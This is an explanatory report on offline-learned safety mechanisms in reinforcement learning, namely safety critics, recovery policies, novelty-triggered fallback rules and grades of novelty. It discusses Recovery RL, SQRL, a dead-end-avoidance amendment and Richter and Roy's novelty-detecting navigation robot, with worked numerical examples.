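# Recovery policies and cautious fallback behaviour learned offline from examples of danger in reinforcement learning

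## How an agent can be prepared for danger before deployment

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers use it to train robots, game players and controllers for communication networks. Because such a program learns partly from its mistakes, researchers have looked for ways to teach it about danger before it acts on its own. Some methods use recorded examples of things going wrong, such as collisions, toppled objects or the deaths of hospital patients. From these, the program learns either a second set of behaviours for getting back to safety or an alarm that triggers a cautious rule written by its designers.

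### Learning by trial and error

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is the world it acts on. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. For a robot that delivers parcels along office corridors, the state might consist of its position, speed and camera image. The actions are motor commands, and the reward might be one point per parcel delivered.

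The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps after the next one is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent has to consider future rewards because a good decision can look bad at first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage to a crowd while its battery runs down. Flying off to recharge earns less for a while than staying in place, but a drone that stays will soon crash.

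Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to explore. Its mistakes are harmless in a game, but not in a kitchen. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. Each time it tips the carton over, a person has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before the robot can continue learning. When a mistake would injure somebody, learning by trial and error may not be acceptable at all.

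*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent with no prior knowledge and no predictive model of its environment will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and suffered the consequences. The researchers tested this on three Atari video games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe, such as the character dying on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without supervision caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. This count is weaker evidence against the agents in Pong, at least, because the researchers invented the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen and the game gave the agent no reason to avoid it.

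Their other comparison is harder to dismiss. In it, the agent lost points for every catastrophe, and in Pong and Road Runner the loss was larger than anything it could earn by playing well. Catastrophes became much rarer, but their rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the three games. The researchers traced the remaining catastrophes in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. After a period of safe play, the agent had to cause another catastrophe to relearn that catastrophes were bad. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) had already reported the same cycle on toy problems, in the type of agent then best known for playing Atari games.

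These agents are about a decade old, but researchers still object to having an agent learn safety from its own accidents. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection against methods that tolerate violations during training in return for better performance later.

An agent can make its mistakes in a simulator, or start by imitating a person who already knows how to avoid danger. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues doubted that either method was enough alone. A simulator has to match reality closely, and people are very hard to simulate, while an imitator that drifts slightly from the person's behaviour can end up somewhere dangerous. They instead had a human overseer watch the agent for four and a half hours and block every catastrophic action, then trained a classifier to copy the overseer's decisions. With the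 classifier blocking actions, catastrophes fell to zero in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001, and the agent found cases that the classifier got wrong.

### Reward under a limit on risk

The classifier in those experiments learned from offline data, meaning experience recorded before the agent acts on its own. Most offline data in robotics shows a task done well, but the data used here has to include failures and doesn't have to include any successes. People can stage the failures under supervision or take them from the logs of a robot that failed while doing some other job. Either way, the failures have to actually happen a number of times, in conditions where they do limited harm.

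To use such records, designers first mark some states as unacceptable. Entry into one of them is a constraint violation. Formally, a function C(s) equals 1 if state s is a violation and 0 if it is not. For the delivery robot, C is 1 whenever its bumper touches a wall. The agent's problem is then to find the policy π that does the following:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{t}\,P_{\pi}\big(C(s_t)=1\big)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

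The left side is the ordinary return. The right side is Thananjeyan and colleagues' formulation of the chance of a future violation, and ε is the highest chance the designers will accept. In their formulation, an episode ends at its first violation, so it can contain at most one. If the second discount factor, γ_risk, equals 1, the sum is the probability that the agent ever violates the constraint. Smaller values give less weight to later violations. With γ_risk at 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in ten steps counts as a risk of about 0.35, and one certain to happen in fifty steps as about 0.005, which is below most limits.

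Bista argues for a separate limit rather than a points penalty for collisions, because an agent may accept the penalty to gain a larger reward. If a collision loses 100 points and a short cut past the wall earns 120, an agent that takes the short cut and collides still gains 20 points. The penalty also has to be on the right scale, which designers seldom know in advance.

The limit applies to an average or a probability, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that methods of this type generally permit failures in individual runs. For example, if a delivery robot's chance of a collision is limited to one in a hundred per trip, it can meet that limit and still hit a wall about ten times in a thousand trips.

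### Signal, switch and response

Solving the constrained problem with a single policy means that one network has to chase reward and avoid danger at once. Most of the systems that learn from examples of danger split the work. A task policy chooses the actions that get the job done, and a separate safety mechanism watches it. The mechanism has three parts:

- a signal of danger, computed from the current state and often from the action that the task policy proposes;
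- a switch, which decides on the basis of the signal whether that action goes ahead;
- a response, which is what the agent does instead.

Control engineers call this arrangement a safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) calls the filter's parts the monitor, the intervention scheme and the fallback policy.

The signal can be an estimate of how likely a violation is. In *Recovery RL*, this estimate comes from a safety critic, a learned function that predicts the discounted probability of a future violation from a state and an action. The signal can also come from a novelty detector, which tests whether the current input is unlike the agent's training data. A novelty detector needs no examples of danger because it flags any unfamiliar input as potentially dangerous.

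The switch is usually the simplest part. Cao and colleagues observe that most existing filters make a binary choice: above a certain safety margin the task policy's action goes through, and below it the safe action replaces it. In *Recovery RL*, the task policy loses control when the safety critic's value exceeds a risk threshold. Cao and colleagues object to such abrupt switching because the agent's proposed action has no effect during an override, so the agent gets little information about how to avoid the next one. Their design mixes the two actions in proportion to the risk. When the mixing weight is one half, the robot's action is midway between those of the task policy and the safe controller, and the variance of the agent's random exploration drops to a quarter.

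Other systems add a step between detecting danger and switching to a fallback policy. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), when a robot's proposed action is flagged as unsafe, a filter first searches for a similar action that its learned safety critic accepts. A learned fallback policy takes over only if the search fails.

Filters of this kind can be proven to keep a system safe permanently. The *Unified Overview* gives two conditions: the system must start in a state from which the response can keep it safe indefinitely, and the switch must block every action that fails the monitor's test while letting the response through. When parts of the filter are learned, the proof also depends on the learning being correct. Thananjeyan and colleagues say their own system shields the agent if the safety critic is correct and the response does lower the risk. The critic and the response are both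 learned from data on particular accidents in particular places.

### Recovery policies and fallback rules

The systems divide into two branches according to where the response comes from.

In the first, the agent also learns how to respond. A recovery policy is a second policy that takes control near danger and steers the agent back to safer states. It trains on the same examples of danger used to train the signal. After training on many records of itself running into walls, the delivery robot might learn to swing its rear end out and reverse when it gets too close to a corner, without an engineer having to design that manoeuvre.

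In the second branch, only the signal is learned. The response is a fallback rule, a cautious behaviour that designers write in advance, such as slowing down or stopping. Thananjeyan and colleagues contrast their own system with a 2017 navigation system by Charles Richter and Nicholas Roy, which learned to predict the probability of a collision for a given plan of action. When the predicted probability was high, Richter and Roy's system activated a hand-designed safety controller.

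A recovery policy can do things that a simple fallback rule cannot, but it needs examples from which to learn a good escape as well as examples from which to recognise the danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also objects that recovery systems add controllers and switching logic. A fallback rule is easy to inspect and works from the first day, but it stays the same whatever the danger. Fallbacks for self-driving cars can be more complicated. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats the fallback after a sensor or mechanical failure as a deliberate manoeuvre towards a safe final state, and warns that the handover between redundant systems can itself fail in ways that the research literature tends to neglect.

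In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) made the same objection to prepared rules and learned recovery. They argued that an agent working for a long time in a complicated environment will meet "significantly novel events very different from those experienced during offline training", and that neither approach will account for these events effectively, especially if they unfold fast. They proposed that the agent should work out a response during the emergency.

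The objection is plausible, but they raise it in their review of earlier work and did not test it. Their experiments compared their own method with random actions and with doing nothing, but not with *Recovery RL* or Richter and Roy's system. The objection is also vague about how different "very different" has to be.

### Three grades of novelty

Suppose the delivery robot has trained on records of collisions with walls, all from the dry corridors of one building. It can then meet something new in at least three ways.

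A **new instance** is a known danger in a new place. For example, a robot moves to another floor and encounters a wall it has never seen. The wall looks and behaves like the old ones, so what the robot learned about walls should carry over if it learned about walls in general rather than memorising the map.

Under **changed conditions**, an agent meets a known danger, but the physics or appearance has altered. Suppose a robot has learned to brake 40 centimetres from a wall in a dry corridor, and the floor has just been mopped. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs about 19 centimetres to stop on the dry floor, where the friction coefficient is 0.6. If water lowers the coefficient to 0.2, it needs about 57 centimetres, so it hits the wall at a little over 0.8 metres per second. The robot detects the right danger and responds in the right way, but does both too late for the wet floor.

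A **new kind of danger** is one that was absent from training. For example, a fire shutter might start to come down from the ceiling as the robot passes under it, when nothing in the training records came from above. A safety critic trained only on walls may estimate a low risk because no wall is nearby, and then the recovery policy is never activated. A novelty detector is more likely to flag the situation, because the image is unusual. But if the fallback rule is to stop, the robot will stop underneath the shutter.

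The grades depend on the data. For a robot whose records include shutters, the descending shutter is only a new instance. The borders between grades are also blurred, because a shutter that has already come down is more or less a wall. The usual technical term, out-of-distribution, describes inputs that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce. It can apply to the wet floor as well as to the shutter, so it does not separate the grades.

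This grading is specific to this report, and published taxonomies classify novelty differently. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of test problems in physical reasoning, uses a hierarchy from SAIL-ON, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA on how AI systems cope with novelty. Its eight levels depend on whether the new element is an object, an agent, an action, a relation, an interaction, an environment, a goal or an event. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) also sorts novelties by their effect on the task. A change can make the best solution longer or shorter, or leave its length the same, as when a door that used to need one key now needs another. Neither scheme measures how much a new danger differs from the dangers in the training records, and the objection of Maguire and colleagues depends on that difference.

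Their examples of unforeseen situations differ in how new the situation is. A worker's hand that suddenly appears in a robot arm's workspace is a new kind of danger if the arm's training never included people. A self-driving car that encounters badly worn lane markings faces changed conditions. The shifted seam that a welding robot faces when its workpiece slips may be only a new instance of a familiar problem.

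## Recovery RL: a robot learns to retreat from staged violations

Recovery RL is an early example of the branch in which the agent learns both a danger signal and how to respond to it. Thananjeyan and colleagues developed it in 2020, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley. Before the robot practises its task, people stage hundreds of accidents for it to learn from.

### Staging the accidents

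The offline data should include many different ways of failing. For the navigation tasks, the researchers repeatedly placed a simulated robot at a random point and steered it into the nearest obstacle. Another task was to lift a red block out from among other blocks without toppling any of them. A simple controller moved the gripper towards the red block, and the researchers added random noise to its movements once it got close, so that it often hit something. A block counted as toppled if it tilted by 15 degrees or more.

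The log of these runs is a set of transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and a label c, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Few of the labels are 1. In the red-block task, 363 of the 20,000 transitions (less than 2%) contained a violation.

A simulator can supply these labels exactly, but a real robot often can't. For the experiments on a physical robot, the researchers trained a neural network to recognise collisions from its motor currents and joint positions, so those labels were estimates too.

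### The safety critic

The labels mark only the moment of collision, whereas a useful warning has to come several steps earlier. The safety critic closes this gap with a recursion, which defines the risk at one step in terms of the risk at the next:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Q is the critic's value for taking action a in state s. If s is a violation, c is 1, the second term disappears and Q is 1. Otherwise c is 0, and Q is the average value at the next step multiplied by the discount factor γ_risk. The average is over the possible next states and the actions the policy might choose in them.

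Suppose that γ_risk is 0.8 and that a robot's policy would drive it straight into a wall, one step at a time. The value at the wall is 1, and each step back from the wall multiplies it by 0.8:

| Steps from the wall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety critic's value | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

If the policy had a 50% chance of turning away permanently at the next step, the value five steps from the wall would be half as large, about 0.16.

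The critic is a neural network whose values are arbitrary at first. Each training step computes the right side of the equation for a recorded transition, using the network's current value for the next state, and adjusts the network to bring the left side closer to it. The violations soon get values near 1. The states one step before a violation then move towards 0.8, the states before those towards 0.64, and so on backwards through the log, so nobody has to label the earlier states as dangerous. The researchers trained two copies of the critic and used the higher of the two values so that errors would tend towards caution.

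If the discount factor is too low, the critic's risk estimates rise only shortly before a violation. If it is too high, the estimates are high across most of the state space and no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones. The researchers tuned the discount factor and the risk threshold for each task.

### The switch

At every step, the recovery policy takes control if the critic's value for the proposed action is above the risk threshold. The simplest navigation task used a discount factor of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. In the wall example, the value is 0.26 at six steps, so the task policy keeps control. At five steps it is 0.33, and the recovery policy takes over. The settings differed in other tasks. In a simulated maze, the discount factor was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15, so if a collision was certain, the recovery policy would take over only two steps from the wall.

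The critic evaluates the proposed action as well as the robot's position. Five steps from the wall, it can assign a high risk to driving on and a low risk to turning round. A task policy that proposes turning round therefore keeps control, and after an intervention it regains control as soon as it proposes an action the critic accepts.

### Learning from being overruled

The safety critic and the recovery policy train on the offline data first. In most tasks, the task policy starts learning only when the robot begins to practise. From then on, all three learn from the robot's new experience.

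The interventions can keep the task policy from learning about its own proposals. Suppose it proposes driving forward, but the recovery policy overrules it and moves the robot back. If the log records the action as "back", the task policy learns about moving back but not about driving forward, and it may keep proposing to drive forward indefinitely. Thananjeyan and colleagues solved this by relabelling the action as "forward" in the task policy's log, alongside what actually happened next, including the reward. The task policy then learns that driving forward near a wall moves the robot back and earns little reward. The critic and the recovery policy have to learn the true physics, so their log keeps the action the robot actually performed.

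On their project page, Thananjeyan and colleagues describe how the two policies interacted in the maze. Early in training, the task policy kept steering the robot straight at the goal, into the walls, and the recovery policy kept preventing it, so the robot bounced back and forth. Later the robot reached the goal with occasional interventions, and by the end it needed almost none.

Relabelling suits the researchers' learning algorithm, which can learn from actions other than its own. According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), relabelling introduces a bias in algorithms that learn only from the current policy's actions.

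### Two ways of retreating

Recovery RL includes two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a network that maps a state directly to one action, which makes it fast. Training adjusts it towards the action with the lowest value from the safety critic, so it depends on the critic being right about individual actions. If the critic gives a dangerous action a value that is much too low, the recovery policy will learn to choose that action.

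The model-based version plans ahead. It first learns from the offline data to predict which state will follow a given state and action. When it has to act, it does the following:

1. It generates 400 possible sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead.
2. It adds up the critic's values along each predicted path.
3. It keeps the 40 sequences with the lowest totals and generates new ones similar to them, for five rounds in all.
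4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again at the next step if it is still in control.

These numbers apply to the tasks in which the robot received positions instead of images. The sequences were 5 steps long in the simplest navigation tasks and 15 in the maze and block tasks. In tasks with camera images, the model compresses each image into a short list of numbers and makes its predictions in that form.

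Both versions did well in navigation, but the model-based version did much better in the block tasks. The researchers suggest that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors. This is reasonable, since a total over fifteen predicted steps depends less on any single wrong value, but they did not test it separately.

### A hazard that is missing from the data

Now suppose that the staged accidents were all collisions with walls, and somebody leaves a hatch open in the floor. The robot in the example is heading for a wall 20 steps away, but if it drives on it will fall through the hatch at the next step, so the correct value for driving on is 0.8. The critic's value is based only on the wall, so it is 0.8^20, or about 0.01. This is far below the threshold of 0.3, so the task policy keeps control and the robot falls in.

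The critic's low value is the correct solution of the recursion for its data, because every recorded transition across that part of the floor has a label of 0. In the simpler navigation tasks, the robot also received only its own position, which would be the same whether the hatch was open or closed. A camera would give the critic an input that changes when the hatch opens, and the network might then produce a high value for the dark patch, perhaps because it looks like a wall. But nothing in the training data connects the patch with a violation, so there is no reason to expect this.

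The recovery policy could even make matters worse, because it moves towards states with low values and the critic gives low values to the open floor. A robot backing away from a wall could therefore back into the hatch.

Recovery RL keeps learning after deployment, so the first fall would add a transition labelled 1, from which the critic could start to learn about the hatch. The offline data were meant to keep the robot from having to learn by falling.

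### The forerunner and its guarantee

The safety critic and its recursion come from an earlier system, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first trained an agent where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator, and then moved it to a riskier task with the critic it had learned.

SQRL draws several actions from the task policy, discards those whose critic value is above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none are left, it takes the action with the lowest value. Because SQRL has no recovery policy, the robot can only choose among actions that the task policy produces. Near a wall, a task policy that has learned to drive fast may not produce any hard braking, whereas a recovery policy can.

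A simulated four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second then had to learn to walk at 0.4. With SQRL, it fell around 5% of the time while learning, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. A simulated hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, although the agent without a critic became better at the rotation itself. The threshold also controlled how much risk the agent took. In a task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent walked around the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

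Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that the discounted chance of failure stays below the threshold if the critic is correct, a safe action always exists and the training data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. The open hatch violates the coverage condition, so the proof does not apply to it. The researchers named inputs from outside the training data as a subject for future work.

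In one experiment they did go beyond the training conditions, raising the friction under the walking robot's feet by 25%, and reported that the method still worked. This change was mild, since the robot still had to avoid falling over, as it had in training. Larger changes seem to be harder. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested how well a critic trained in the same way as SQRL's predicted unsafe runs of a block-pulling task. Its balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 0.5, fell from 0.85 to 0.66 after they changed the task's appearance and set-up.

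### How well Recovery RL worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot, with ten runs per method in simulation and three on the robot. Four of the simulated tasks involved navigation, one of them from camera images. The other two were versions of the red-block task, one of which had a second robot arm moving back and forth through the workspace.

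They compared it with an agent that ignored the constraint and with five methods, including SQRL, that train a single policy to earn reward and avoid danger at once. Some subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, while others weight the critic's value and adjust that weight during training. All the methods used the same basic algorithm to learn the task, and those with a safety critic trained it on the same offline data. The researchers also tuned the competing methods for each task. This makes the comparison fairly strong, because differences in the results should come mostly from how each method uses the critic.

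Each method's score was its number of successes divided by its number of violations, with 1 added to both to avoid dividing by zero. In simulation, Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The older methods generally completed the task about as often but had many more violations. The exception was the red-block task with the moving arm, where Recovery RL succeeded less often than the best alternative.

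The ratio becomes very sensitive when violations are rare. An agent with 300 successes and no violations scores 301. One violation cuts this to about 150, and a second cuts it to about 100. In the two simplest navigation tasks, Recovery RL had almost no violations, so a large ratio there can depend on a handful of them. Because the ratio also counts successes, a 20-fold gain doesn't mean 20 times fewer violations.

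The surgical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, whose cable-driven arms are not very precise. It had to bring an instrument's tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red plastic obstacles, using only small images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio was 3 times that of the next best method. But the researchers compared it with only two alternatives on this robot, and three runs are too few to measure the gain reliably. Thananjeyan and colleagues give larger gains on their project page, 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on the robot, but don't explain the difference, so the paper's figures are safer to use.

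### Which parts mattered

The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time in the red-block task. Performance was much worse without training on the offline data, and the robot hardly ever completed the task without relabelled actions. Stopping the critic and the recovery policy from learning during practice lowered performance much less.

The robot practised in the same workspace where the researchers had staged the accidents, so the offline examples already covered most of what the critic needed to learn. This last result therefore doesn't show that online learning is unimportant. If the robot faced a danger missing from those examples, such as an open hatch, the critic could learn about it only online.

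The red-block robot still did well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000, and its performance dropped significantly only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller set had the same share of violations as the full one, it contained about 18 violations. This is encouraging for anyone who has to stage accidents on real equipment, although the result comes from a single simulated task with a few blocks.

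### What happened in the remaining accidents

Recovery RL reduced accidents but did not eliminate them. In a supplement to the paper, the researchers counted how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The two simplest navigation tasks had too few violations for a useful figure. In the others, the results were as follows:

| Task | Offline transitions | With a violation | Recovery already active, model-free | Recovery already active, model-based |
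|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Red block | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Red block with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not run |

In both mazes and the ordinary red-block task, the recovery policy was active in most of the accidents. The critic had predicted a violation and the switch to the recovery policy had worked, but the agent still failed to escape. The critic may still have been at fault in some of these accidents, since they include any in which its warning came too late for escape. They do show that an agent can recognise a danger it has trained on and still fail to avoid it.

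Thananjeyan and colleagues found the result encouraging, because a robot that can detect that it is in trouble could call a human supervisor instead of using a recovery policy. That would make sense in the ordinary red-block task, as long as the call came early enough. It would not have helped the surgical robot, because the recovery policy was not active during any of its accidents, so the robot would not have called the supervisor. The researchers concluded that the critic was the weak point in that task. The model-based version also missed most of the accidents with the moving arm. The critic thus did worst on the real robot and in the one simulation where something else was moving, the two tasks closest to the conditions in which people would want to use such a system.

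All of these accidents involved familiar dangers. For each task, the researchers collected the offline data in the same environment where they later tested the robot, with the same walls in the same places or the same blocks on the same table. Even the moving arm was part of the workspace where they had staged the accidents. Of the three grades of novelty, the experiments hardly tested new instances and did not test changed conditions or new kinds of danger. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers on robots with altered physics, lists the need for offline data from the same environment as a limitation of such methods.

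The experiments therefore neither support nor refute Maguire and colleagues' claim that learned recovery will fail in significantly novel events. The open-hatch case gives a reason to expect failure, but that reason is based on how the critic works, not on a measurement.

### Dead ends and needless caution

Other researchers have kept the overall design and changed the critic. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), for example, uses Recovery RL's critic as the baseline for a newer one. An earlier change addresses the problem of a critic that predicts danger where there is none.

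Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, argued that the critic in Recovery RL should not judge danger by the chance of an accident if the task policy carries on, because the task policy performs badly at the start of training. They compare the critic to a beginner who drives off a narrow road a few times and concludes that narrow roads are too dangerous to use. The recovery policy then keeps the robot away from places the critic has wrongly judged too dangerous, so the robot never collects the experience that would correct the critic.

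Thananjeyan and colleagues define their critic slightly differently from this description. Their critic evaluates the task and recovery policies acting together, so its values should fall as the recovery policy improves. But the task policy is still clumsy, and the offline data consist largely of robots being driven into things, so the complaint about excessive caution can still be right.

Zhang and colleagues had the critic evaluate the recovery policy alone, so it estimates whether the robot could still escape if that policy took over after a given action. A state from which no policy can escape is a dead end, and only actions that lead into dead ends need blocking.

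In the example with the wall, suppose that the robot can still stop if it brakes two steps away, but not if it brakes one step away. Five steps from the wall, the original critic's value is 0.33 and the recovery policy takes over. With a perfect recovery policy, the amended critic's value there is 0, because the robot could drive on for another step and still stop in time. The value stays at 0 until the robot is two steps away. At that point, driving on has a value of 0.64 and braking a value of 0, so any threshold between the two will block driving on and allow braking. The task policy therefore keeps control for three more steps than it does with the original critic.

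The researchers proved that this works in general. If every dead end leads to a failure within H steps, a threshold of γ^H keeps the robot out of all of them. The proof assumes a world without randomness and a critic whose values are exactly right. Neither assumption holds in practice, so they advise a smaller threshold. The amended robot also has less room for error because it goes closer to the wall and relies more on the recovery policy to stop it.

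They tested the amendment in Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal while keeping out of hazardous areas. Each pair of numbers below gives Recovery RL first and the amended system second:

| Task | Average return | Violations in training | Violation rate in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 / 2.9 | 311 / 119 | 3.8% / 2.3% |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 / 20.8 | 92 / 86 | 0% / 1.8% |
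| PointGoal1 | 1.2 / 14.1 | 408 / 236 | 7.8% / 3.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 / 15.4 | 1,006 / 786 | 4.3% / 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 546 / 706 | 22% / 4.8% |

The gain in task performance is very large in three of the five tasks. In PointGoal1, an agent with no safety mechanism earned 12.6, while Recovery RL earned 1.2, so its robot got almost nothing done. The safety results are more mixed. The amended system had fewer violations during training in four tasks, but its finished policy was less safe in two. The researchers ran Recovery RL themselves, and the version they describe uses the model-free recovery policy, which was the weaker one in the red-block task.

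The researchers also measured the needless caution more directly by attaching each safety mechanism to a task policy that had trained without one. In StaticEnv, Recovery RL's mechanism took control in 42% of steps and the amended mechanism in about 1%, and neither robot had any violations in 500 test episodes.

The amendment does not help with dangers missing from the data, and one of its details makes the problem of the open hatch worse. Zhang and colleagues stop training the critic and the recovery policy once the robot starts to practise, because a fixed safety mechanism gives the task policy a more stable environment to learn in. The task policy could still learn from a fall through the hatch, because it would lose the rest of its reward, but the critic's estimate of the hatch's risk would stay as low as before.

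## Richter and Roy's robot: slow down when the view is unfamiliar

A safety critic trained on collisions with walls has not learned to warn about an open hatch. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, addressed such gaps with a robot that detects unfamiliar surroundings. The robot uses a neural network to predict collisions from camera images. If an image is unlike the training images, the robot ignores the network and drives in a cautious way that needs no training. In familiar types of surroundings, where it could rely on the network, it drove 50% faster than a robot that was always cautious.

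### Driving without a map

The design builds on an earlier one from the same group, a radio-controlled car with a laser scanner. In *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, by Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), the car had to reach a goal as quickly as possible in a building without a map. The scanner detects the space ahead, but not what is round the next corner.

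A conventional planner assumes that space it can't see may be blocked, so it takes only actions that leave the car able to stop within space the scanner has shown to be free. The car therefore slows from 4 metres per second to 1 as it approaches a blind corner. The researchers used this rule both as the fallback and as the baseline for comparing the car's speed.

The rule is usually too cautious, because most corridors continue round the corner. In the researchers' example, a car that has learned this takes the same turn at 6 metres per second.

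### Labelling crashes that never happened

To learn which blind turns are safe, the car needs examples of turns that end badly. The researchers behind Recovery RL staged accidents for this purpose, but Richter and colleagues generated their examples in a simulator:

1. They put the simulated car at a random position in a map and computed what its scanner would show from there.
2. They picked a random action that would not hit any visible obstacle.
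3. From the end of that action, they searched the true map, including the parts hidden from the car, for a collision-free path covering the next three actions, or about 6 metres.
4. They labelled the example 0 if such a path existed and 1 if it did not.

So a label of 1 means that the car will crash whatever it does next, which Zhang and colleagues later called a dead end. Because the search looks ahead, the labels give early warning of a crash, which Recovery RL's safety critic has to compute recursively.

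The model learns from these labels to predict the chance that an action will make a crash unavoidable. The car then chooses the action with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost}(a) = J_a + h(a) + J_c\,f_c(a)$$

Here J_a is the time the action takes, h is the estimated time from the end of the action to the goal, f_c is the predicted chance of a crash, and J_c is the penalty for a crash.

Suppose the penalty for a crash is 20 seconds. Taking a corner fast would get the car to its goal in 10 seconds with a 1% chance of a crash, for an expected total of 10.2 seconds. Slowing down would take 13 seconds with no risk, so the car goes fast. Now suppose the car is in a type of building absent from its training data. Without similar examples, the model reverts to a built-in assumption that driving into unseen space is dangerous. If it estimates the risk at 50%, the expected total for the fast turn rises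 to 20 seconds, so the car slows down.

In familiar types of building, this car was 80% faster than the conventional planner, and Richter and colleagues reported no collisions in their experiments.

### From four numbers to a camera

The 2015 model received only four numbers about each situation: the distance to the nearest known obstacle along the car's path, the average range in a cone ahead, the length of the straight free path and the car's speed at the end of the action. The researchers assumed that a fundamentally different environment would produce different numbers, which is not always true. For example, a laser beam mostly passes through clean glass, so a corridor that ends in a glass door can produce the same four numbers as an open one.

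A camera might show the door frame. In his 2017 doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, Richter also points out that images contain useful information well beyond the range at which a robot can reliably measure the shape of its surroundings. The later system therefore predicts collisions from raw camera images. It labels the images itself, a technique called self-supervised labelling.

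According to Richter, the robot can start with no training. Every view is unfamiliar at first, so it drives cautiously. As it collects images and learns from them, it can drive fast in more types of environment.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

With four numbers, the model can check whether any recorded example has similar values. Images are harder to compare, because two photographs of the same corridor taken a few centimetres apart can differ in most of their pixels. Richter and Roy used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its middle layers are too small to hold the whole image, so it has to compress the image and then rebuild it. It learns to do this by using features the training images share, such as the lines where corridor walls meet the floor, so it should rebuild images without those features less accurately.

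The reconstruction error measures how badly. For an image x with K pixels and its reconstruction y, it is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_k-y_k)^2$$

Suppose a tiny image has four pixels of brightness 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. If the autoencoder returns 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, the error is 0.005. For an unfamiliar image with the values 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, it might return 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, because it was trained on images that are brighter in the middle. The error is then 0.205, 41 times as large.

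According to Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, Richter and Roy counted an image as novel if its error was higher than the errors of 99% of the training images. This threshold can be set without examples of novel images, but about 1% of familiar images will also trigger the fallback rule. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average, although the false alarms would probably come in bursts because consecutive pictures are similar.

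Richter and Roy say in their summary that the robot reverts to its cautious behaviour because the view is novel. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead describe it as reverting because the predicted chance of a collision is high. On Richter and Roy's account, the robot can react to the hatch even if its collision predictor gives a low risk.

This is the strongest point of the design. Nobody has to stage an accident with a hatch, or even anticipate hatches, as long as the picture looks different enough from the training images. Richter and Roy conclude that their method can be used in arbitrary environments, whether or not the robot has been trained for them.

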